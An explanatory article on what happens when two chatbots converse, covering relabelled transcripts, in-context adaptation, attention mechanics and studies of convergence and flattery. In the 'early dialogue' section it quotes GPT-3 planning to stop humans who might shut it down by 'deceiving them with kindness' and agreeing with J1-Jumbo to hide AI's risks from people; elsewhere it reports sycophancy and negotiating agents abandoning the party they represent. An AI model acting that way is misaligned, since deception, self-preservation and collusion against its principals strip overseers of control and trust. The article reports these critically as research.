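# Cooperation and learning between chatbots in conversation with each other

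## What happens when two chatbots are connected

Companies build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to talk with people, but two chatbots can also talk with each other. A person or a short program pastes each reply from one into the other, and the conversation continues without any other human input. Hobbyists have done this for years. Researchers now do it under controlled conditions, partly because companies have begun to build systems in which AI models negotiate and solve problems with one another. People who watch these conversations often get the impression that the chatbots cooperate and quickly learn from each other. Whether they are right depends on how the chatbots work and on what "cooperate" and "learn" mean.

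### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The continuation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. The model's only other source of information is its context. It reads this text, made up of its instructions and the conversation so far, before each reply.

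The instructions usually come at the start of the context, in a system prompt that the company or a developer writes. A system prompt can be very short or many pages long. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) used one prompt of a few lines for twelve models in an experiment. The prompt gave the assistant's name and maker, described the setting as a casual chat with a person, and asked for helpful and natural replies. One model never received it, because the software sent it under a label that the model's message format discarded. That model ran on its built-in default prompt instead, so a chatbot may have instructions even when nobody has given it any.

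A chatbot is first trained to predict text from a very large body of writing, which produces a base model that will continue any text in any style. Post-training then turns the base model into a helpful assistant, largely by adjusting its weights to favour answers that people or other models have rated highly. Post-training matters a great deal when two chatbots talk to each other, because it is designed for conversation with humans. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, note that researchers generally attribute models' tendency to agree with and flatter their conversation partner to post-training. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, suspect that post-training also makes models too accommodating when the partner is another model.

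### One exchange, step by step

Chatbots sort what they read by message type. Most recognise three, which Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, list as system messages (the instructions), user messages (what the person wrote) and assistant messages (what the model itself wrote). There is no type for "another chatbot". Suppose a program connects model A, from one company, with model B, from another. The simplest version of the loop goes like this:

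1. The program sends A its system prompt and an opening user message, for instance "Hello". A returns a reply.
2. The program saves that reply in two places. In A's copy of the conversation it gets the label "assistant". In B's copy it gets the label "user", as if a person had typed it.
3. The program sends B its own system prompt and B's copy of the conversation. B answers.
4. The program adds B's answer to both copies with the labels the other way round, then sends A the whole of A's copy, from the opening "Hello" onwards. A answers, and the loop returns to step 2.

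The developer has to send the whole transcript each time because the model keeps nothing between replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state* guide describes each request as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default and adds that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, since a developer can write them. A model therefore continues from whatever history the transcript contains. Both companies can also store the history on their own servers, but this only saves the developer from resending it, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input at every turn. Each model also has a length limit, which was 128,000 tokens for one 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a conversation that exceeds the limit loses text or has to be shortened.

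Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating long conversations between two models, put the loop into a formula. Let the history after t messages be a list of pairs (s, c), where s is the speaker and c is what that speaker wrote. For each model i, the software rewrites the list so that every speaker becomes either SELF or PARTNER. Call the result C(i, t). The next message y is then a random draw:

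y ~ p_θ( · | C(i, t) )

Here p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each possible message. The context C is indexed by t because it grows with every turn, while the weights θ stay fixed. Anything B learns from A during the conversation must therefore come through C. Each reply is drawn at random from p_θ, so the same context can produce different replies.

The relabelling affects how the models behave, because each is the assistant in its own context and its partner takes the place of the person who needs help. In *Pond algae*, a blog post, Coyne describes asking ChatGPT and Claude to play experienced gardeners and pasting their replies back and forth, beginning with a complaint about an overgrown pond. Within a few turns, both were thanking each other and offering more advice that neither had asked for. When Coyne requested a summary, ChatGPT described Claude as someone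 who had sought advice, and listed among its own recommendations two plants that Claude had named. In *Chatbot Fight*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports similar trials. The developer saved dozens of chats between bots with six or seven different personalities, some of them rude, and found that the bots kept asking how they could help each other and hardly ever had a practical discussion.

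Davidson and colleagues compare three ways to connect two chatbots. The first is to present the partner's messages as if a user had written them. The second is to paste the entire dialogue into a single user message, which should make flattery less likely but is far from the back-and-forth that the model was trained for. The third is to explain in the system prompt that the user is only relaying messages, and to tag every message from the other model accordingly. Davidson and colleagues chose the tags, partly because some services refuse a history that opens with an assistant message. The first method therefore needs an invented first line, and nobody knows how that line affects the rest of the conversation. Someone who sees only the finished dialogue cannot tell which method produced it, or whether either model had any indication that its partner was a machine.

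### Degrees of "unscripted"

Connecting two chatbots always involves some choices made in advance. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that kept these choices about as few as possible. One of two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, received a seed sentence, and each then continued the other's latest text for 25 rounds, with no system prompt and no earlier history. Neither model was a chatbot in the usual sense, because neither had been post-trained.

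The least structured way to connect two finished chatbots is to open with "Hello" or an invitation to talk about anything. Nautilus reports that Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with openings such as "You have complete freedom". *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a conversation of this kind between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. No person steers these conversations, but post-training has already determined much of how each chatbot talks.

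Assigning a topic or role narrows the conversation further. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns. In the main version, the researchers created the disagreement by using the system prompt to tell one model that it "intrinsically" believed in, for example, tuition-free college, and the other that it believed the opposite. In a variant, both models were neutral discussants.

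Researchers can also give the two chatbots a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which two models with set roles work through a job, such as a programming problem, without continuous prompting by a person. Davidson and colleagues gave each of two models a map of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and asked the pair to find a route. Both models had to agree to every move, but they could choose how to communicate. The most constrained tasks are games with fixed moves, in which a model's whole contribution may be one word, "cooperate" or "defect", and the software counts the points.

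Most controlled studies are towards this scripted end. Ko and Geiping observe that earlier work on several models together mostly uses tasks with explicit objectives and measurable outcomes, such as mathematics, coding or games. Maiti and colleagues found very few studies of two independent models talking freely. According to Davidson and colleagues, even among studies of teamwork, the great majority prescribe a message format that both sides know beforehand. Scripted tasks are more practical to study because a game produces a score, unlike a chat about consciousness. As a result, the best measurements don't come from the open-ended conversations that most impress onlookers.

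### What "cooperate" and "learn" can mean

*Robot teamups* (Richter, 2025), a University at Buffalo news story with a headline about "unscripted alliances", says that chatbots can learn to cooperate without being told to. The story uses both "learn" and "cooperate" in several senses at once.

Cooperation can mean that the speakers agree, compliment each other and offer help. It can also mean that they succeed at a joint task, whatever their tone. Or it can mean giving up an individual gain for mutual benefit. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

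Agreeable talk, success at a task and sacrifice don't always occur together. When Davidson and colleagues paired Claude Sonnet 4 with a copy of itself in the maze, it sometimes got stuck asking for agreement instead of proposing the next move, so agreeable talk got in the way of success. Solving the maze isn't evidence of sacrifice either, since neither model could have gained by letting the other down. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them sales negotiations between agents (models that act over many steps, often with tools), with one agent acting for a customer and the other for a seller. About 93% ended in a completed deal. But in 5% to 70% of those, depending on the model and the setting, one agent, more often the customer's, abandoned its role and began to talk like its partner. Judged by completed deals alone, the agents cooperated almost perfectly,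 even though some customers' agents had begun arguing for the seller.

Learning between chatbots can mean three things. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour caused by what is in the context, with the weights unchanged. If A writes positions in the maze with the row first and the column second, and B starts doing the same, B has adapted, but a copy of B without that transcript would show no sign of the change. Stored notes are text that software saves from one session and puts into the context of a later one, as chatbot memory features do. Lasting learning is a change in the weights, which remains when the context is gone. It doesn't happen through conversation alone, because someone has to train the model again. OpenAI, for example, says it does not train on what developers send through its programming interface unless they explicitly consent. The rapid changes that strike observers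 come from the context, since nothing else about the model changes between one reply and the next.

### An early dialogue

*What Does an AI Say to Another?*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, is a good test of these distinctions. It connected OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo by hand, with each reply copied from one model's public test page to the other's. Both models only continued a text, so the conversation was written as a script with two named characters. The script began with human-written text: an introduction that made both characters witty, friendly and very knowledgeable about human nature, and a few sample lines to set the subject.

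The characters wonder why humans would build something more intelligent than themselves. J1-Jumbo lets GPT-3 decide how to approach people, and GPT-3 chooses to be as nice as possible. J1-Jumbo objects that people will manipulate GPT-3 and might decide to kill it. GPT-3 replies that it would stop them, "probably by deceiving them with kindness", and J1-Jumbo calls this a good plan. Later they agree to hide from humans how hard AI will be to handle. Near the end GPT-3 suggests that they learn more about humans, J1-Jumbo agrees, and they say goodbye. The words "I agree" occur six times in the conversation.

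The transcript shows only agreeable talk, and the agreeableness counts for less because the introduction had specified friendly characters. The exchange can look like cooperation and learning because the two models make a plan, one takes the lead at the other's request, and the plan changes in response to criticism. But the pair had no task at which they could succeed or fail, and neither model gave anything up, since neither stood to gain anything.

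Neither chatbot's weights changed during the conversation, and the procedure saved no notes for a later session, so any learning could only have been in-context adaptation. The context clearly shaped GPT-3's line about deception, which makes sense only as an answer to J1-Jumbo's question, but context shapes any coherent reply. One transcript cannot show whether J1-Jumbo's objections changed the course GPT-3 would otherwise have taken. The author suspected that a few reruns could easily have produced a resolution to be as mean as possible, and attributed one sudden change of subject to the temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. To test whether the objections made a difference, an experimenter would have to run the same opening many times, with and without them in the transcript, and compare what GPT-3 wrote next.

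## How a model adapts within a conversation

Chatbots sometimes change their answers after talking to each other. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, then asked again after each model had debated the matter for ten rounds with a model from another family. GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. Some of these switches must be due to chance, because each reply is a random draw, but probably not many, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to political questions after researching them on the web.

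The set-up favoured changes of opinion, because the researchers told each debater to win the other over and picked questions on which different companies' models often disagree. A friendly chat may well move opinions less. In a further test, one model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude over two to ten rounds. Stated opinions moved early, while the actions the models chose in a related task kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

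None of these models' weights changed, so the explanation has to be in how a fixed model uses a longer context.

### Attention

Nearly all current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Inside the network each token is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A typical layer has two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes the result. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe what the attention part does with each new token:

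1. It multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of trained weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value.
2. It adds the key and the value to a memory that already holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens.
3. It compares the query with every key in the memory and gives each token a score for how well they match.
4. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the highest scores.
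5. It outputs the average of all the values, each counted in proportion to its share.

For instance, if three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The output is then mostly the first token's value, with smaller amounts of the other two. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and different heads can give the largest shares to different tokens.

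By the twentieth turn, the trained matrices in step 1 haven't changed, but the memory may hold thousands of keys and values from what both chatbots have written. The same matrices therefore produce a different average, which leads to a different reply. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) describes this store of keys and values as the model's working memory.

### Copying from earlier text

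The best-understood example of a model using its context is copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes the attention heads that do this, called induction heads. If token *a* was followed by token *b* earlier in the text, then when *a* appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier *b* and makes *b* more likely as the next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan, where the model should follow the next "Michael" with "Jordan" rather than "Jackson".

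This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Jordan" is marked as coming after "Michael". At the second "Michael", the induction head's query matches that mark, and the head passes on the information that "Jordan" should come next.

Researchers have tested this explanation by switching the heads off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with made-up token sequences that a model could predict only from patterns in the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

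Copying also depends on parts of the model other than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes a similar test on eight small open models. Removing the strongest induction head damaged copying, but removing the feedforward part of the same layer damaged it about as much or more. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, so these results are only a rough guide to the chatbots that people use.

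*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines copying without reference to who wrote the earlier text. If one chatbot calls a square of a maze "row 3, column 2", copying makes its partner more likely to use the same format. Two chatbots can therefore come to share names, formats and stock phrases within a turn or two. But repeating tokens can't explain how a chatbot changes its mind in a debate, or becomes more effusive without reusing its partner's words.

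### The context as evidence

A broader explanation starts from the fact that a language model has read many kinds of text and has to continue whichever kind is in front of it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the context as evidence about hidden "concepts", such as a topic, a task or a type of speaker. For a concept k and a context C, Bayes' rule gives

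p(k | C) ∝ p(C | k) · p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of the concept before the conversation, and p(C | k) is the probability of this conversation if the concept applied. The model's next message is then a mixture of what each concept would produce, weighted by how probable the concept is given the conversation.

Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 at the start that a chat is an exchange of compliments and not an ordinary request for help. Suppose also that each round of messages is three times as likely in an exchange of compliments as in a request for help. Each round then triples the odds, and the probability rises from 1% at the start to 8% after two rounds, 45% after four, 88% after six and 98% after eight.

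So the change is slow, then sudden, then slow again. Bigelow and colleagues found curves of this shape when they gave models more and more examples of a behaviour. Their equation closely predicted the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta (a correlation of 0.98 on data they had not used to fit it). In the equation, each further example counts for somewhat less than the one before, which stretches the curve out. The close fit makes the equation a good description of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that a model calculates odds internally.

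In the made-up example, the fifth round raises the probability from 45% to 71%, so the chatbot's tone may change visibly at that point. An observer could easily attribute the change to something special in the partner's latest message, although it carried no more evidence than any of the four before it.

### The context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a context affects a transformer layer in the same way as a particular change in the layer's weights would. This makes the comparison between reading a context and learning more exact.

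Take one layer and simplify it to an attention part followed by a feedforward part, whose first operation is to multiply its input by a matrix of weights W. Let x be the current token and C the context before it. Write A(x) for the output of the attention part when it reads x alone, and A(C, x) for its output when it reads x after C. The context can reach the feedforward part only through the difference between the two, δA = A(C, x) − A(x). Now define

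ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where A(x)ᵀ is the vector A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The theorem states that the layer gives the same output in two cases: when it reads x after C with weights W, and when it reads x alone with weights W + ΔW. To check this, multiply the changed weights by A(x). Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the fraction cancels:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W δA = W A(C, x)

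Everything after this multiplication is identical in both cases, so the outputs are too.

The smallest useful example has two dimensions. Let W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1).

- With the context and the original weights, the result is W A(C, x) = (1, 2).
- Without the context, the original weights give W A(x) = (1, 0), so the context has changed the second entry from 0 to 2.
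- To get the same change from the weights, take δA = (0, 1), which gives W δA = (0, 2). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and dividing by 1 gives ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].
- The changed weights are W + ΔW = [[1, 0], [2, 2]], and multiplying them by A(x) = (1, 0) gives (1, 2), as before.

Other changes would also have worked. The second entry of A(x) is 0, so the second column of ΔW could contain any numbers. The formula gives the smallest change that works.

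The change also works only for the token it was made for. Suppose the next token x′ has A(x′) = (0, 1) and A(C, x′) = (1, 1). With the context, the correct result is again (1, 2). But the weights made for x, applied to (0, 1), give (0, 2), the same as the original weights. For x′, the formula produces a different matrix, [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because no computer carries it out. The computer processes the context with the original weights, and ΔW only describes the result. If the developer sends the next message without the transcript, A(C, x) becomes A(x), so δA and ΔW are both zero. To make the change permanent, someone would have to write it into the weights.

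The theorem needs few assumptions. A(x) must not be zero, and the simple version leaves out the connections that carry a token's vector around each part of a real layer. Dherin and colleagues also prove a version for a stack of layers with these connections, which requires a second correction to a vector that the layer adds to its output. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the result to the designs of the open models Gemma, Llama and Falcon. In one test, they asked a small Gemma 3 model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and recalculated the weights for every token. At full numerical precision, the altered model produced the same words.

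The theorem doesn't show that chatbots retrain themselves as they talk. The equality holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network that produces gibberish. Dherin and colleagues also show that the sequence of changes, as the model reads one token after another, has the form of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. But they point out that any sequence of additions to W can be written that way, as a matter of algebra. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise caution that the equivalence doesn't show that a model runs such a learning procedure. Dherin and colleagues' better evidence comes from small transformers that they trained to fit straight-line relationships, where the implicit changes reduced the error in much the same way as real training on the same examples. It is unknown whether anything similar happens when a large chatbot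 reads an argument about ethics.

### Whether this is learning

Researchers usually call in-context adaptation "in-context learning". Some define the term broadly. *Nested Learning* (2025), for example, uses it for any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from a given context. Researchers disagree mainly about whether a model can acquire an ability from its context that it didn't have before.

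*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses a standard definition, under which a learner has learned a task from examples if its error on new cases probably stays below some limit, even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. In-context adaptation can meet this definition in principle, so de Wynter measured how well it does in practice, using four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) and nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros. Most of the data was arbitrary symbols, so that the models would have to rely on the examples and not on what they had read in training. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

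Accuracy improved with more examples and was highest with 50 to 100, far more than the handful people usually give. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 16% for working out the balance on a vending machine after a series of purchases. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did badly at first, but with enough examples they did nearly as well as with the original instructions. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but "relatively weak", because the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt more than the rule behind them.

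The models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, expecting them to do better. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. The more durable finding is the sensitivity to unfamiliar cases, which de Wynter expects reasoning models to share.

Gupta and colleagues cite this work and call adding examples to a context a "shallow form of adaptation". Their own experiment suggests that a model can adapt more deeply without any change to its weights. They left a model's weights alone and used training to find a short series of keys and values, which they placed at the start of the attention memory. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model then scored 44.8 points higher than with the best selection of ordinary examples. Two connected chatbots can't use this method, however, since they can only send each other text.

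Others think that a context mostly selects abilities that a model already has. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assume that a model's training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild conditions, a limited number of examples is then enough for the model to perform one of these tasks with its weights unchanged. In their analysis, the model identifies the task more than it learns it. Dherin and colleagues review experiments that bear on this. In one, replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones did little harm to performance, which makes sense if the examples only indicate the kind of task. But later work found that larger models do begin to follow swapped answers, which selection alone doesn't easily explain.

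The opposing view is that training gives a model a general procedure for learning, which it then applies to whatever is in the context. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) offers theoretical support by proving that a transformer can adapt to the difficulty of a new task as efficiently as any method could, even on some tasks that differ from those in training. But the proof shows what a suitably trained transformer can do, and chatbots may not do the same. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites contrary evidence from transformers trained to fit lines to examples by least squares, a standard statistical method. They failed when the prompts differed from those in training, whereas a model that had learned the method would have succeeded. The paper concludes that the theory is unsettled even for the simple tasks on which in-context learning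 reportedly works. Niu, Dutta and colleagues, in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, also call the mechanism controversial, with some researchers attributing it to memorisation and others to a symbolic algorithm that develops in training.

Selection among behaviors the models were already capable of explains most of what onlookers notice when chatbots talk to each other. Both of Coyne's gardeners could be effusive before they met, and GPT-5 could argue either side of a moral dilemma before it debated anyone. Better evidence of learning would be a chatbot that learned from its partner a rule that wasn't in its training text, then applied it to cases unlike the partner's examples.

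### Why adaptation is fast

A model can adapt in context without practice, because a token's keys and values enter the attention memory as soon as the model reads the token and can affect the next token it writes. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) contrasts this with learning in the weights, where a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction errors. That process is usually slow and incremental. In a chatbot, it happens before the conversation starts and produces the attention heads and knowledge that the model uses during the conversation.

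How fast a chatbot adapts depends heavily on what it already knows. One message may be enough to get it to write coordinates with the row first, because it has seen both orders many times. De Wynter's models needed 50 to 100 examples to do their best on unfamiliar tasks, and they never did well on some of them. When a chatbot adapts to its partner within a turn or two, it probably already knew the new behaviour.

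### What limits it

Attention takes much more computation as a conversation gets longer, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes about half a million comparisons per head, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million. Irie and Gershman explain that this is why the length is limited. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the model loses some of the text, along with any change in behaviour that depended on it, unless later messages have repeated the point.

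Problems begin well before the limit. According to Gupta and colleagues, the advertised context length often overstates how much text a model can use reliably, and performance tends to level off or fall as the relevant information gets further away. They also note that a longer context dilutes attention. The shares in step 4 always add up to 1, so each added token leaves less attention for the earlier ones. Two chatbots may agree on a convention in their second turn and drop it by the fortieth, even though the agreement is still in the transcript.

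Chatbots also imitate their own earlier replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents in simulated environments, including mazes, games and web tasks. They found that when a model writes the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gives unusually high attention to tokens around the tenth position in its previous replies. As the conversation grew longer, attention to the model's own replies rose steadily, attention to the user's messages stayed about the same, and attention to the system prompt fell. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia. The model treats its past replies, including bad ones, as examples to follow.

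If that is right, deleting old turns should help, and on average it did. Wan and colleagues compared keeping the full history with keeping only the last six rounds, and with deleting all but the latest round whenever the history reached twelve. The average scores over eight environments were:

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
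| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

In the maze, Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full history and 83 with periodic deletion. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds barely helped Qwen3-8B on average, and the other two models did slightly worse with one. But GPT-4o mini did better with its full history in a household simulation and a web-shopping task, presumably because it needed some of the information that the other methods discarded.

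Deleting a history removes more than the model's own replies, so these scores don't isolate imitation as the cause. Wan and colleagues came closer to isolating it by generating actions with a long and a short history, then training the model to prefer those from the short one. This reduced Qwen3-8B's attention to the matching positions in its earlier replies by about 11%, and its average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B's average with the full history fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9. Inertia is probably one cause of the decline in long conversations, but the evidence for how much it contributes is mixed.

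Wan and colleagues tested single agents in simulated environments, not pairs of chatbots. If their finding also applies to pairs, two chatbots may learn less from each other than they seem to. Each chatbot wrote about half of the transcript it reads, and that half would influence its writing more as the conversation grew longer. Two chatbots that both began with polite offers of help might keep making them mainly because each is repeating itself. Deleting old turns could break the pattern, but would also delete anything useful the pair had worked out in them.

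## Where open-ended conversations between chatbots end up

Long conversations between chatbots tend to settle into a recognisable style or subject. Researchers call that style or subject an attractor if a model's conversations keep settling into it whatever the starting topic. A chatbot that mainly imitated its own earlier replies would end every conversation in its own manner, while one that mainly imitated its partner would end differently with each partner. Ko and Geiping looked for both effects by comparing self-play, in which a model talks to a copy of itself, with mixed-play, in which two different models talk.

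### Self-play

The conversations Ko and Geiping studied were 20-turn debates, usually with assigned sides, on subjects from zoos to the death penalty. Most of the seven models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To compare messages, the researchers used SBERT, a program that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then subtracted from each vector the average for its debate subject, so that what remained reflected how a model wrote about the subject more than the subject itself.

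When each model debated a copy of itself, the debates began in much the same region for all the models, but each model's debates then moved towards a different region. The same happened when both copies were neutral discussants, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

But the regions are broad and only weakly separated. Ko and Geiping report a separation score above 1 for every model, but that score can't be below 1. Their silhouette score is a better test. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the others. Grouping the final messages by model gave 0.07, and grouping them by subject gave −0.03. A score of 0.07 is low, but randomly shuffled labels almost never matched it. The ending of a debate therefore depends somewhat on which model wrote it, and less on the subject.

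The transcripts show the differences more clearly. Late in a few selected debates between copies of the same model, two copies of GPT-4o mini praised each other's commitment, and GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing one statement about responsible students in nearly identical words. Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, repeated slogans word for word. Claude Haiku interrupted the debate to comment on its pattern.

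### Mixed-play

To measure what a partner changes, Ko and Geiping compared the last messages of the two kinds of debate. For a given subject, let s_A and s_B be the vectors of the last messages that models A and B write in self-play. Let m_A be A's last message when its partner is B, and m_B be B's last message when its partner is A. Pair contraction is the reduction in the distance between the two models:

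C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

C is 100% if both models finish at the same point, 0% if they finish as far apart as they did in self-play, and negative if they finish further apart.

Contraction doesn't show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping define the partnerward pull α, which measures how far A has moved along the straight line from its own self-play ending to B's:

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

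The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An α of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and 1 means movement all the way to the partner's self-play ending. The dominance of A over B is the difference between the two pulls:

Δ = α_B − α_A

It is positive if B moves towards A more than A moves towards B.

Take three invented points in a plane: s_A = (0, 0), s_B = (10, 0) and m_A = (4, 8).

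- A's movement is m_A − s_A = (4, 8), and the line to B's ending is s_B − s_A = (10, 0).
- Multiplying and adding gives 4 × 10 + 8 × 0 = 40. The squared length of the line is 100, so α_A = 0.4.
- A has also moved 8 units sideways, which α ignores.

The fourth point is m_B = (8, 5). The two mixed-play endings are 5 units apart, compared with 10 in self-play, so C = 50%. The same calculation from B's side gives α_B = 0.2. A's dominance over B is therefore 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so B pulled A more than A pulled B.

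Across 17 pairings (one pair of models appears twice), contraction averaged 23.6%. It ranged from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano. Average α was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.266, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.665, which had only one partner. Influence was often lopsided. Claude Haiku's dominance was about 0.5 over Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, but close to zero over Qwen 3.5.

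These figures probably overstate how much the models influenced each other, because the two mixed-play messages come from the same conversation, while the two self-play messages come from separate ones. Two closing messages about the same point will be fairly similar even if neither model has changed its style, and that similarity counts as contraction.

Random variation in the self-play ending s_A raises the pull, α_A, even if B has no effect, because s_A appears in both factors of the formula. If all four endings were random draws from the same distribution, α would average about 0.5, close to the average that Ko and Geiping found. The difference between Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano is more informative than that average, though a model that varies more from run to run will also tend to score higher.

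Sideways movement was also large, averaging 0.82 of the distance between the self-play endings, but ordinary variation between a model's own debates would produce about 0.75.

### Traits and opinions

The models' messages are better evidence of influence. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. They then compared each model's scores in conversations with a given partner to its scores in self-play.

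Two traits clearly passed from one chatbot to its partner. The first was commenting on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku did this often, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Models paired with Claude Haiku scored about 0.15 higher than when they talked to copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. The second trait was flattery, which Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini raised in their partners by about 0.1 on average. When Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, they ended up exchanging compliments and hardly mentioned uniforms.

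Over the course of the debates, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1, and direct rebuttals became less than half as common. The average scores of six models at the start and end show that they became agreeable in different ways:

| Model | Agreement | Flattery | Comments on the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.48 |
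| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.37 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.07 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.15 |

Stated opinions changed less consistently. After every turn, each model rated six statements about the subject from 1 to 5. In mixed-play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle from either side. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. When both speakers were neutral discussants, each model settled at its own level and didn't become more extreme. Two chatbots can therefore sound much more agreeable at the end of a debate without reaching the same position.

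Part of the rise in agreement may come from the debate format, as models assigned a side may later return to what they would have written without one. It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. The study ran the largest one, Claude Opus 4.5, only in ten-turn self-play because of its cost.

### Grammar and style

Chatbots also adapt their grammar to each other in ways a casual reader would miss. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different ways of speaking and paired each with every other to discuss what makes a good day. For each grammatical construction in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, then made the same check against an unrelated conversation for comparison.

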